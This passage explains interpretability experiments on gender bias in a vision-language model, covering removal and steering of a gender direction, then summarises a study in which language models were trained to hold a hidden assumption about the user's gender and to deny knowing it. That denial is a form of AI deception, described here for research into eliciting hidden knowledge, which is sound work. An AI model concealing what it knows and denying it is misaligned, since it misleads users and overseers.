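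The removal test provides better evidence. The researchers removed a gender direction from Qwen2-VL's layer 16 activations for the pictures, then asked the model to guess again. Each figure below comes from 20 pictures.

| Occupation | Guessed female before | Guessed female after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
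| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

The change for librarians is only two pictures, but the change for nurses is much larger. In a separate test on three occupations, adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share of female guesses from about 22 to 100 per cent, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

Together, these tests are good evidence that an ambiguous picture can evoke a female association that affects the model's guess. They don't explain why the models so often guess "male", because removing the direction made male guesses more common. The pictures also still contained some gender cues. For instance, changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female score. Since the models had to answer with a gender, the results may not apply when a model is only describing someone's work.

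### A model with a known assumption

Researchers can test methods like these on a model whose hidden assumption they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained one model to answer as if the user were a woman and another as if the user were a man, and trained both to deny knowing the user's gender. Information from a trained model's activations helped a second model guess the gender, but the best methods that used only the trained model's text worked better.
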